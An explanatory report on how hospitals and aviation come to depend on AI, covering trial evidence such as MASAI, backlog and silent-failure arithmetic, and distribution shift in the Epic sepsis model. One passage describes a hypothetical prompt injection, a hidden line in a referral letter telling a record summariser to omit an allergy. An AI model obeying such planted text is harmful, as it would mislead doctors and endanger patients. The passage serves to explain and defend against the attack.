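# Depending on AI in diagnosis and aviation: malfunction, attack and safeguards

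## How diagnosis and flight come to depend on AI

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to read scans, warn staff about patients who are getting worse and summarise medical records. Airlines and air traffic authorities use it to predict which parts will wear out and to plan traffic flow, and several companies want to bring it into the cockpit. A service depends on AI once it can no longer maintain its normal safety or volume without the AI. This dependence is not a fault in itself, since hospitals also depend on electricity, but they have generators and everyone notices a power cut. An AI system may have no backup, and it can fail while appearing to work normally.

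### Learned components and conventional automation

An autopilot holds an aircraft's altitude by following rules that engineers wrote for how the controls should respond to an error in height. Other engineers can read these rules, test them and trace each one to a requirement. Conventional automation like this flies an airliner for most of a typical trip.

A learned component gets its behaviour from training on data. The developers collect examples, such as chest X-rays that radiologists have labelled healthy or diseased, and run a procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its answers mostly agree with the labels. They then test the program on images they left out of the training. Because the developers never write a rule for what a tumour looks like, they have no such rule to check when the program misses one.

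EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, described the difference between conventional and learned software in a paper for a September 2026 meeting of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. Engineers normally break a requirement down into smaller ones until every piece of software has its specification. EASA (2026) warned that this method may not fully describe how learned components behave, because their performance depends so heavily on the data. A new operating context or a model update can change that performance. This difference affects how far evidence from one field applies to the other, because most recorded failures of learned components come from medicine, while aviation's long record of trouble with automation almost entirely involves conventional software.

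A diagnostic detector is the simplest learned component to follow from end to end. It takes in an image and outputs a score, say between 0 and 1, which is higher when the image resembles the diseased examples from training. The software raises a flag only if the score is above a threshold someone has chosen, perhaps 0.6. The flag may mark a spot on the image or move the scan up the radiologist's queue.

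Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a detector works. Sensitivity is the share of sick people it flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. Suppose 10,000 people have a scan, 100 of them are sick, and the detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% (invented but realistic figures). It flags 90 of the sick people and misses 10. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 healthy people, so only about 15% of its flags are correct. Lowering the threshold for a flag would catch some of the missed ten but cause more false alarms, and raising it would reduce false alarms but miss more sick people. A person has to decide which error is worse, because the software cannot determine that.

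Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner whose images are slightly darker than the training images. Such a difference between training data and the data in use is called a distribution shift. If every score drops a little while the threshold stays at 0.6, more sick patients score below it and are not flagged. Staff see fewer flags, but everything else looks the same. This is called a silent failure because the system keeps running and gives no sign that its output has become worse.

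### What hospitals and doctors use now

Image reading has the longest official record. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised. In *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, Mesko (2026) counted 1,614 entries in September 2026, of which 1,230 were in radiology and 154 in cardiovascular medicine. In *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee and Youn (2026) found an average of two authorisations a year between 1995 and 2015, compared with 331 in 2025.

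The list is a poor guide to dependence, though. An updated version of an old product can count as a new entry, and Lee and Youn point out that an authorised device has not necessarily been adopted. An entry also doesn't mean that anyone has shown the device helps patients. Of 1,357 devices that researchers checked, only three had been studied for their effect on outcomes such as death or readmission, according to TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits*.

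Some of the listed software does triage, sorting patients by urgency. A program that spots a suspected stroke on a brain scan can move that scan to the front of the queue and alert a specialist. The FDA may file such a tool under radiology even though emergency doctors or neurologists act on its results, so "radiology AI" also affects care in other departments.

Risk alerts work on the patient's record instead of an image. The software combines test results, vital signs and history into a score for, say, the chance that an inpatient will deteriorate, and applies a threshold to it in the same way as image-reading software. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analysed a national survey in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. They found that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic records in 2024, up from 66% in 2023.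 Around nine in ten of those hospitals used it to predict risks for inpatients. Among hospitals belonging to a larger system, 86% used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent ones. The researchers counted older statistical models as predictive AI, and about half the hospitals approached did not respond.

Record summaries and chatbots run on large language models, which produce text by predicting likely sequences of words. They don't produce a score on which a hospital could set a threshold, and their errors read as fluently as their correct answers. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reported that 31.5% of hospitals already had generative AI, the broader category that includes these models, built into their records systems, and another 24.7% planned to within a year. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented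 Intelligence* found that 28% of doctors used AI to summarise patients' charts and 17% used it to assist diagnosis, both up from 12% in 2024. The survey's headline figure of 81% includes doctors who were unsure which tools their practice offered; 72% used at least one tool.

Mesko found no device on the FDA list that uses generative AI, so all of this activity sits outside it. So does the largest use of all. More than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT for health information, according to an OpenAI analysis cited in ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* (2026). (ECRI is a non-profit organisation that tests medical devices and studies patient safety.)

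### What aviation uses now

Aviation uses machine learning mostly on the ground. In predictive maintenance, a model checks sensor records for patterns that have preceded breakdowns, so mechanics can replace a part before it fails. A European Commission official told an EASA conference in August 2025 that transport was already using AI for predictive maintenance and to optimise traffic flows, Airport Industry-News reported.

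The biggest current project is in traffic planning. In June 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gave the startup Air Space Intelligence an $875 million contract that includes an AI planning system named SMART. The Air Current reported that operational validation would start in the autumn, with full use due by the end of 2028. SMART uses airline schedules, weather and other constraints to predict congestion, sometimes months ahead. Before the award, Flying magazine described it as a tool for long-term planning only. Bloomberg Law's *FAA Taps Air Space Intelligence for AI Traffic Control Tool* (2026) describes a somewhat wider role for the company's two tools. One uses real-time aircraft positions, and the other identifies possible conflicts and proposes solutions to controllers. Both accounts describe software that advises the people who direct aircraft.

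The collision avoidance equipment that airliners already carry is conventional. It interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and applies logic that engineers specified. A newer product for small aircraft and helicopters uses a neural network, a common kind of learned component, to look for other traffic in camera images. AIN (2025) reported in June that its developer, Daedalean, expected certification by the end of that year. In October the pilots' association AOPA wrote that no safety-critical AI had yet been certified for civil aviation, and that Daedalean's product would probably be the first.

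AI that advises pilots in the cockpit is at the demonstration stage. One finalist in a competition at an EASA event in September 2026 was a system that helps crews organise information and compare options when something goes wrong. Its maker stressed that "the pilot remains the decision-maker", according to AVweb.

So learned software has very little authority over an airliner. EASA sorts aviation AI into four levels. Level 0 systems process information with no link to a decision, Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems cooperate with people under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention in real time. The agency's first proposed rules cover only Levels 1 and 2, and they were still in draft in September 2026. EASA (2026) released a discussion document in June that explores Level 3, including operations with no human present. But the agency expects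 near-term uses to be "incremental rather than dramatic", and that seems right for passenger aircraft. Today, aviation depends heavily on conventional automation rather than learned software.

### How an aid becomes a dependence

People can come to depend on AI without deciding to. The chest X-ray detector, for example, starts as an optional aid. The radiologist reads the scan and consults the software if she wants to, so switching it off would change almost nothing.

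After a year or two, the software has become a routine aid. It processes every scan, staff read the flagged ones first, and the department has come to plan its schedule around the faster pace. If the software failed at this stage, the department would have a slow and unpleasant week, but staff would still read the scans.

Then the software replaces staff or steps. The hospital drops the second reader, leaves a vacancy unfilled, or lets the software clear scans that look normal. Each choice may be sensible, and the savings are real. But after that, switching the system off creates a backlog on the first day, and the hospital has to hire people to work through it.

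In the last stage, staff have no practised way of working without AI. The radiologists who used to work without the software have retired or lost the habit, the younger ones never learned, and nobody has used the written procedure for working by hand. Money cannot fix this quickly. In the American Medical Association survey, 70% of doctors were concerned that medical students and residents would lose skills to AI, though this measures worry about the future, not actual loss.

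EASA usefully distinguishes routine aid from replacement in its discussion of AI tools that aviation organisations use in their own work. A tool needs formal qualification if people rely on its output in a safety-related activity without fully and independently verifying it, but may not need it if someone does that check. The same software can therefore be an aid or a replacement, depending on whether people still verify its output.

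Adoption figures don't show how far along this path a hospital is. 71% of hospitals use predictive AI, but that figure doesn't measure how many could manage without it at short notice. Staff can easily believe their hospital would cope, and they can test this with little effort by switching the system off for a planned shift and counting what doesn't get done.

### Malfunction, attack and unavailability

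A malfunction is a harmful error or stoppage that nobody intended. ECRI's staff asked a chatbot about electrosurgery, which uses an electric current to cut or seal tissue. They asked whether they could place the return electrode over a patient's shoulder blade, and the chatbot's answer was yes. ECRI warns that following this advice would have put the patient at risk of burns.

In an adversarial attack, someone manipulates an AI system's inputs, training data or instructions to make it err. For example, a person could hide a line of text in a referral letter telling the hospital's record summariser to leave out an allergy. The summary would look ordinary to the doctor. Hiding instructions in material that a language model will read is called prompt injection.

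An AI system can become unavailable even when nothing is wrong with it. If a network fault takes down a hospital's electronic records, the risk alerts inside them disappear too. ECRI ranked poor preparation for "digital darkness", a sudden loss of access to electronic systems, second among its 2026 technology hazards.

These overlap partly, since a software crash is a malfunction that also makes the AI unavailable, and criminals can cause an outage on purpose. In practice, staff notice an outage and can switch to a fallback, a prepared way of carrying on without the AI. A wrong answer from a running system gives them no reason to use the fallback, and an attacker can work to keep the error from being noticed.

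### From one system's error to a society's problem

An AI that makes fewer mistakes than human readers can still create a new kind of risk, partly because one system serves so many people. Suppose 1% of the people scanned are sick and the detector's sensitivity slips from 90% to 85%. It would miss five more cases in 10,000 scans and 5,000 more in ten million, all from one cause.

That would matter less if patients and staff had an alternative. If a second reader still checked every scan, they would catch many of the 5,000. Alternatives can also disappear for reasons unrelated to AI. ECRI expects rising costs and the closure of hospitals and clinics to push more patients towards using chatbots as a substitute for professional advice. Those patients are already at the replacement stage, although no hospital made that decision for them.

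When many users rely on the same supplier, they lose the protection that comes from variety. Chang and colleagues found that 80% of hospitals with predictive AI got at least some of it from the company that supplies their records system. Among hospitals using the market leader's records system, 90% used predictive AI, compared with 50% of hospitals using other suppliers' systems. A rough calculation from the survey's counts suggests that about seven in ten of the responding hospitals with predictive AI are the market leader's customers. These hospitals do not all run the same model, but a flaw in something they share could affect many of them at once, which is called a common-cause failure. A patient who seeks a second opinion at another hospital might also be assessed by the same software. Air traffic planning may be heading the same way. According to Flying, Air Space Intelligence claims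 that its existing platform manages more than 40% of US air traffic.

### Why ECRI ranked AI in diagnosis first

In March 2026 ECRI put "navigating the AI diagnostic dilemma" at the top of its annual list of patient safety concerns, above reduced access to rural care and the return of preventable diseases. ECRI warns in the summary of its *Top 10 Patient Safety Concerns 2026* that "unchecked dependence on AI tools" can increase diagnostic errors, perpetuate bias and erode critical thinking. *Navigating the AI Diagnostic Dilemma*, also by ECRI, adds that the tools can struggle with open-ended diagnostic reasoning and can produce wrong answers that look authoritative. It also names automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. ECRI asks hospitals to set usage policies, record when AI has informed a diagnosis and train clinicians in what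 the tools cannot do, but it does not want hospitals to abandon them.

The ranking is an expert judgement. According to Fierce Healthcare's *AI-fueled misdiagnoses, rural care barriers are 2026's top patient safety threats*, panels scored each nominated topic on severity, frequency, breadth, how hard the problem is to recognise or fix, and the pressure it puts on an organisation. AI in diagnosis plausibly scores high on breadth and on being hard to recognise, however much harm it causes now. Some of the supporting evidence is also weaker than it looks. ECRI cited American Medical Association figures showing that the share of doctors using AI rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024, but the association's 2026 report splits that 66% into 48% who used at least one application and 18% who were unsure what their practice offered.

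There are no firm counts of harm yet. No central body in health care tracks how often AI tools give misleading output or how often the error reaches a patient, according to ECRI (2026), which widened its incident-reporting network in August to cover AI errors. In ECRI's survey of 124 people, mostly quality, safety and risk managers, 9% reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision. Asked whether they had encountered an incorrect or misleading output in the past year, 31% said yes, 34% said no, and 35% were unsure.

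## Weighing what AI adds against what would stop without it

Nobody has a reliable count of the harm, so a hospital or airline has to work out its own exposure. It should start by listing what its AI does, by function rather than by product, because one product often does several jobs and losing each has a different effect. For each function, managers need to record what it decides, how many cases it handles, how long the service can run without it, who could do the work instead, and how well they would do it.

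### The dependence inventory

It is best to describe the software's decision as an action on a single case, such as "sends this mammogram to one radiologist instead of two". An entry like "supports reading" is too vague to show what would change if the software stopped. The count of cases should include those the software doesn't flag, since not flagging a scan is also a decision.

How long a service can wait depends on the work. A screening mammogram can sit unread for several days, but a scan for a suspected stroke needs prompt reading. An air traffic authority could probably manage for a week without a forecast of next season's congestion. If it had set its staffing on the assumption that controllers have a tool that proposes ways to keep two aircraft apart, it could not manage without that tool. Aviation inventories should also state whether each function is learned or conventional, because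 the evidence about how it fails will differ between the two.

Managers are most likely to make mistakes when recording who could do the work without the AI, because they may list only a job title. They need to list named people and the hours each has free. If the same six radiologists are the fallback for five functions that all run on one server, a server failure would stop all five at once, and the radiologists might be able to cover only one. How well fallback staff would do the work is often unknown, because nobody has recently measured their performance without the AI. Managers can then enter "unknown", which warns readers that the fallback hasn't been tested recently.

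Some AI functions matter very little. In the LungIMPACT trial, researchers used AI at five English hospital trusts to move abnormal-looking chest X-rays up the radiologists' queue. The median wait for a report fell from 47 hours to 34, according to the NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays does not speed up lung cancer*. But patients with lung cancer still waited a median of 44 days for a diagnosis, against 46 without the AI, a difference that could easily be chance. The delays came later, in booking scans and clinic appointments. These hospitals could therefore lose the queue-sorting function indefinitely without slowing lung cancer diagnosis.

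The same software might matter more if it prompted a second look at X-rays on which radiologists had reported no abnormality. It flagged 53 such X-rays from patients who had cancer, and those patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis. A hospital that used the software this way would need a separate entry for that function.

### What AI adds to breast screening

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, rates the evidence of benefit from AI as strongest in breast screening and colonoscopy. Most of the evidence for breast screening comes from the Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence).

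European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, which made up 7.2% of the group. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots, and radiologists turned on these marks after looking at the images without them. Radiologists always decided whether to recall a woman for more tests.

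| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers in the AI group than in the control group, as Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive. Finding more cancers doesn't help patients if the growths would never have troubled them, but the AI group had no more of the lowest-grade early growths than the control group.

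A better test is the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading if they could rule out a rise of more than 20%. They narrowly did so, with a plausible range from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. According to press material carried in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), AI reduced these cancers by 12%. That claim is too strong, because the difference was 11 cases and could easily be due to chance.

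Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer turned up in the following two years. So most of the extra cancers would probably have surfaced later than that, or never. Earlier detection may still have helped many of these women, and the next screening rounds should show how many. Until then, the higher sensitivity makes AI look a little better than it may be, because every cancer found at screening counts as a success, including any that would have stayed harmless.

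The trial is less informative about dependence, because the hospital never became dependent on AI. Half the women were still getting double reading, and the radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read, so they kept practising without AI. Hernström and colleagues reported that when a software failure left 342 examinations without an AI analysis, the women got ordinary double reading. This fallback worked because the hospital still had the people to do it.

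Routine use has shown similar results, but this evidence is weaker because it lacks random assignment. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review, cites a German study of 463,094 women in which the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. In Denmark's screening programme, reading workload fell by 33.5% with AI. Many Swedish regions have started using AI in screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

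### What AI adds to colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to die of bowel cancer. The AI analyzes the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a growth.

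The US Veterans Health Administration put these detectors into 42 randomly selected facilities between October 2022 and February 2023 and compared them with 97 others, using data on more than 334,000 procedures from before and after. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) reported that detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the equipped sites and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the control sites. Relative to the controls, the detectors added about 4.9 percentage points.

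GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes the result as a 22% higher likelihood of finding an adenoma, but the 22% is a rise in the odds. The detection rate rose by about a twelfth at the equipped sites, which is still a respectable gain for doctors who were already good. Even those with rates above 65% improved. The researchers knew whether a detector was available but not whether the doctor used it in a given procedure, so the effect of using one could be larger.

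The Veterans system has since bought detectors for all its facilities, which perform about 240,000 colonoscopies a year. If the gain holds everywhere, doctors will find an adenoma in nearly 12,000 more procedures each year. Nobody knows yet how many cancers that prevents. The groups did not differ significantly in cancer detection, and the researchers had no data on the size of the growths.

Losing this AI, unlike losing the mammography software, would not create a backlog, because doctors still perform every procedure and, where the researchers had timings, took about as long with the AI as before. Detection would fall back to around 51% if the doctors had kept their skills, which a Polish study of colonoscopists gives some reason to doubt. Trainees are a particular worry because a detector could hide their lack of skill until the detector is taken away, according to an editorial published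 with the Veterans study and reported by Calafiore (2026) in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*.

The inventory entries for these functions might look like this:

| Function | What it decides | Cases | How long the service can do without it | Who could do it instead | How well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammogram triage | Whether one or two radiologists read an examination | About 53,000 in the MASAI AI group | Days, if staffing has fallen | A second radiologist | 5.0 cancers found per 1,000 women, down from 6.4 |
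| Colonoscopy detector | Where to draw a box on the video | About 240,000 a year in the Veterans system | Indefinitely | The same doctor, unaided | Adenomas in about 51% of procedures, down from 55%, if skills hold |
| Chest X-ray queue | Which X-ray a radiologist reads first | About 93,000 in LungIMPACT | Indefinitely | Nobody needs to | No clear change in time to diagnosis |

### The backlog when the AI stops

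Suppose a department screens 500 women a day. Double reading takes 1,000 readings. AI triage cuts that by 44%, to 560, and over a few years the department lets its staffing shrink to match. If the AI then stops working and the department returns to double reading, each radiologist has about 1.8 times as many readings to do (1,000/560).

Nobody can work at 1.8 times the normal pace for long. If the radiologists keep to their usual hours, they can double-read scans for 280 women a day, and the other 220 wait. With 25% overtime, they manage 350, and 150 wait.

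| Time without AI | Women waiting, staff cut | Women waiting, staff cut, 25% overtime | Women waiting, staff kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 220 | 150 | 0 |
| One week (5 working days) | 1,100 | 750 | 0 |
| One month (20 working days) | 4,400 | 3,000 | 0 |

The backlog would also remain after the AI is back, because the smaller department has only enough capacity for each day's new arrivals. With 10% overtime, the department would need more than four months to clear the backlog of 4,400.

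When the AI stops working, a department that kept its staff has no reading backlog, but some of the biopsies, clinics and other scans that its radiologists will have taken on in the time the AI saved have to wait. This is probably the best place to have the disruption, because the department can choose what to postpone.

The problem looks much smaller when measured in hours. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues assumed that a radiologist reads about 50 examinations an hour in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, the 2023 safety analysis of MASAI. At that speed, the missing capacity is 8.8 hours a day, and the month's backlog is a little over one month's work for one full-time radiologist. A single department could borrow that time from a neighbouring department. If fifty departments lost the same software at once, they would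 need 440 extra hours a day between them, and their neighbours would also need help.

The smaller department could also drop the second reading. With one radiologist per mammogram, it would need to do 500 readings a day, and it can do 560. Lång and colleagues cite an analysis of earlier studies suggesting that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. Among the 10,000 women screened in a month, single reading would therefore miss about four cancers that double reading would find. Keeping double reading would leave 4,400 women waiting, of whom about 22 would have a cancer that double reading could find. For a long outage, single reading looks like the better choice, unless the radiologists have become worse at reading alone.

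### Comparing the yearly benefit with the expected loss

The same department screens 120,000 women in a year of 240 working days. At the MASAI rates, AI helps it find about 168 more cancers a year than double reading would. The expected yearly loss is the chance of a failure that year multiplied by the harm it would cause.

A visible outage barely changes the result. If the AI is down for a month once every five years and the department switches to single reading, the department misses the 14 extra cancers the AI would have helped find that month, plus about four more. That averages under four a year.

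A silent failure is worse. Suppose an update makes the software give low scores to many cancers, and the lone radiologist, reassured by the scores, misses half of the cancers that double reading would have found. This assumption is pessimistic, since a person still looks at every image. Over three months, the department would miss 75 cancers that double reading would have caught, plus the 42 extra cancers normally found with the software, for a total of 117. Even if this happened every year, the yearly benefit of 168 extra cancers found would still be larger.

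That result assumes that finding an extra cancer is as valuable as finding one that double reading would have found. This may be too generous, because 76 extra detections came with only 11 fewer interval cancers, or about one for every seven. If each extra cancer counts for only a seventh as much, the yearly benefit falls from 168 to 24.

| | Extra cancers count fully | Extra cancers count one-seventh |
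|---|---|---|
| Yearly benefit | 168 | 24 |
| Loss from a three-month silent failure | 117 | 81 |
| Yearly chance at which loss cancels benefit | Never | 30% |
| Loss from a year-long silent failure | 468 | 324 |
| Yearly chance at which loss cancels benefit | 36% | 7% |

On the most pessimistic assumptions here, a year-long failure about once every fourteen years would cancel the benefit, while on the most favourable ones hardly any plausible failure rate would. Whether the benefit survives therefore depends mainly on how much an early detection is worth and how long a silent failure lasts. Learning the value of early detection requires longer follow-up of the women in the trial, which the department can do little about. But it can greatly shorten silent failures by checking the software's results often enough to catch them within weeks.

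### The cost of refusing AI

These sums compare AI with a fully staffed department, and many departments are far from fully staffed. The UK has 32% fewer consultant radiologists than it needs, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*. About four-fifths of the department heads knew of patients whose condition had worsened because of delays caused by the shortage. AuntMinnieEurope's *NHS spent £1.4B on radiologist shortage fixes in 5 years* reported that nearly a million scan results in England took longer than a month in 2025. Ireland's breast screening service has missed its target three years running and is now exploring AI, according to The Irish Times' *AI being examined for use in State's breast cancer screening* (2026).

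Without AI, patients like these may wait a long time for a diagnosis, and some can die because of the delay. If the example department were 32% short of radiologists, it could do only 680 of the 1,000 daily readings that double reading requires, and 160 women a day would not have their scans read. AI triage would reduce the work to 560 readings, which the department could handle. If it later lost the AI, it would be no worse off than before, as long as it still had the same number of radiologists.

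Departments that use AI may not keep enough staff to work without it. Once 560 readings are enough, vacancies are hard to justify. In 2025, 38% of UK radiology departments had a recruitment freeze, twice the share of the year before. The places that gain most from AI are also the most likely to give up the staff they would need if it failed.

AI doesn't always relieve a shortage. In the census, 58% of departments used AI to help interpret images. Of those, 13% said it had reduced their workload and 15% said it had increased it. MASAI's savings came from changing the rule about who gets a second reader, which installing the software doesn't do by itself. The UK's EDITH trial will test both AI triage and AI in place of the second reader, according to the ISRCTN registry's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast*. The College welcomed the trial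 in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, but warned that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

The main objection to the case for AI is that a good average result is weak evidence about rare, widespread failures. The MASAI trial enrolled women for about 20 months. If a serious failure strikes a site once in ten years, the researchers had roughly a one-in-six chance of seeing one. They also used a single version of the software with one make of mammography machine, which removed two common sources of failure. Relying on the average also means assuming that the harm per patient stays the same however many hospitals fail together, but in practice hospitals run out of radiologists to borrow.

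This seems right, but it is a better argument against cutting staff than against using AI. Jessie Gommers, first author of the paper with the final results, similarly said in press material carried by ecancer that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI", because at least one radiologist still has to read every mammogram.

Because a radiologist still reads every mammogram, even the leanest department in the example could read each one once without AI. The department might want to save more readings by letting the software clear scans with scores of 1 to 7 alone, since radiologists found only six cancers in 30,464 such examinations in the MASAI safety analysis. It would then need about 150 readings a day. If it cut its staff to match and the AI stopped, about 350 of each day's 500 women would have nobody to read their mammograms.

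## Finding how diagnostic AI malfunctions

To stop silent failures sooner, a hospital has to know what to look for. Diagnostic AI goes wrong for several unrelated reasons even when nobody attacks it, and a test that exposes one kind of fault can miss another. Monitoring the software's output and investigating when it looks odd works badly, as some simple arithmetic shows.

### Why the alarm count hides a silent failure

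Suppose a programme screens 100,000 people a year, 500 of whom (0.5%) have the disease. At a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the detector flags 450 of the sick people and 4,975 of the healthy ones. Then its sensitivity falls to 80%.

| | Sensitivity 90% | Sensitivity 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people flagged | 450 | 400 |
| Sick people missed | 50 | 100 |
| False alarms | 4,975 | 4,975 |
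| All alarms | 5,425 | 5,375 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 8.3% | 7.4% |

Missed cases double, but the total number of alarms falls by only 50, which is less than 1%. Chance alone typically moves the yearly total by about 70, so nobody would notice the drop. The great majority of alarms are false, so a rise in specificity from 95% to 95.05% would lower the total by the same amount.

Confirmed cases are a better guide, because they fall from 450 a year to 400. But the monthly fall is only from about 38 to 33, which is well within ordinary variation, so the programme might need most of a year to be confident that something was wrong.

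It is much quicker to run the detector on stored scans from people who are known to have the disease. It should flag about 180 out of 200 such scans, but only about 160 after the fall in sensitivity. Chance almost never produces a gap that large. But the stored scans all came from the old equipment, so this check would catch a bad software update and miss a problem with a new scanner.

### Different hospitals and different patients

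Distribution shift can occur whenever a model moves to a new hospital. The most thoroughly studied example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 7% of those stays. The model caught 33% of the cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. These figures imply that it raised an alert in nearly one stay in five, and that about seven in eight alerts were false.

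The researchers also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic's model scored 0.63, far below the developer's own figure. Part of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. Epic had relied on billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise to be clinically useful, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Hospitals should therefore check how a supplier defined the illness when they read its accuracy figures.

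The same model's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in tests at other hospitals, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reported that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. This is probably because very ill patients often have a fast pulse and abnormal blood results for reasons other than sepsis, which makes those signs less useful for identifying it.

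All of that is now out of date for many hospitals, because Epic released a second version in 2022 that it can retrain on each hospital's own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. It performed better than the old version at every site. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers set each one's threshold at the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

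| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The thresholds differ a lot, even though the model was retrained for each site. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and nothing on the screen would have shown staff that it was missing the rest.

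At Michigan, the new model would flag about 19% of patients to catch 60% of sepsis cases. In 2021 the old model flagged a similar share and caught 33%. That is an improvement, but the comparison is rough because the two studies defined sepsis differently. The later study also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against relying on scores that early. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, and counting them as missed would lower the 60% to about 42%.

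Staff would still have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that develops within the next 12 hours. Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, used the new version, while more than 100 still used the original.

A hospital can check for distribution shift by running the software on its own past patients and comparing the results with their eventual diagnoses. It should break the results down by scanner, ward and patient group, because a good average can hide a group for which the software works badly. The 2026 study found no large differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those explained by how common sepsis was in each group. Published studies often omit this breakdown. Of 43 recalled AI devices in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, 13 had a reported clinical study, and only one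 of those studies gave results by sex.

### Cues that have nothing to do with the disease

Training rewards a model for using any pattern that predicts the label, even one with no medical meaning. Suppose radiographers use a portable X-ray machine for patients too ill to leave their beds, and its images carry a small marker in one corner. These patients are more likely to have pneumonia, so a model trained to detect it can score well by responding to the marker. It would then overestimate the risk for anyone X-rayed in bed and underestimate it for a sick person who walked in.

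The first Epic model had a similar problem with records instead of images. One of its inputs was antibiotic orders, which doctors place when they already suspect an infection, so the score could rise because a doctor had spotted the problem. This makes a model look accurate in a study while giving staff little new information. Wong and colleagues list this among the likely reasons for the Epic model's poor results.

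To test the second version for the same weakness, the researchers counted only alerts that came before a doctor had ordered antibiotics, a blood culture or a lactate test, rather than every alert before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The AUC fell only slightly, from 0.82 to 0.80 at Michigan and from 0.92 to 0.90 at MetroHealth. The typical correct alert came about seven hours before the doctor's first order at Michigan and about three hours before it at MetroHealth, so the model seems to give some early warning.

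For images, the most direct test is to remove the part that matters. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a general test of how well AI models understand pictures, tried each question without its picture and rewrote or removed those that could still be answered. A hospital could blank out the lungs in a set of chest X-rays and leave the borders, labels and markers. If the detector can still tell sick patients from healthy ones, it is relying on something other than the lungs. The hospital can also compare scores within a group of X-rays that share the cue it may be relying on, for example by testing only on portable X-rays.

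### Invented content in language models

A large language model has no built-in step that checks each statement against the source. If a document is blank, illegible or in an unexpected format, the model may still write a fluent summary.

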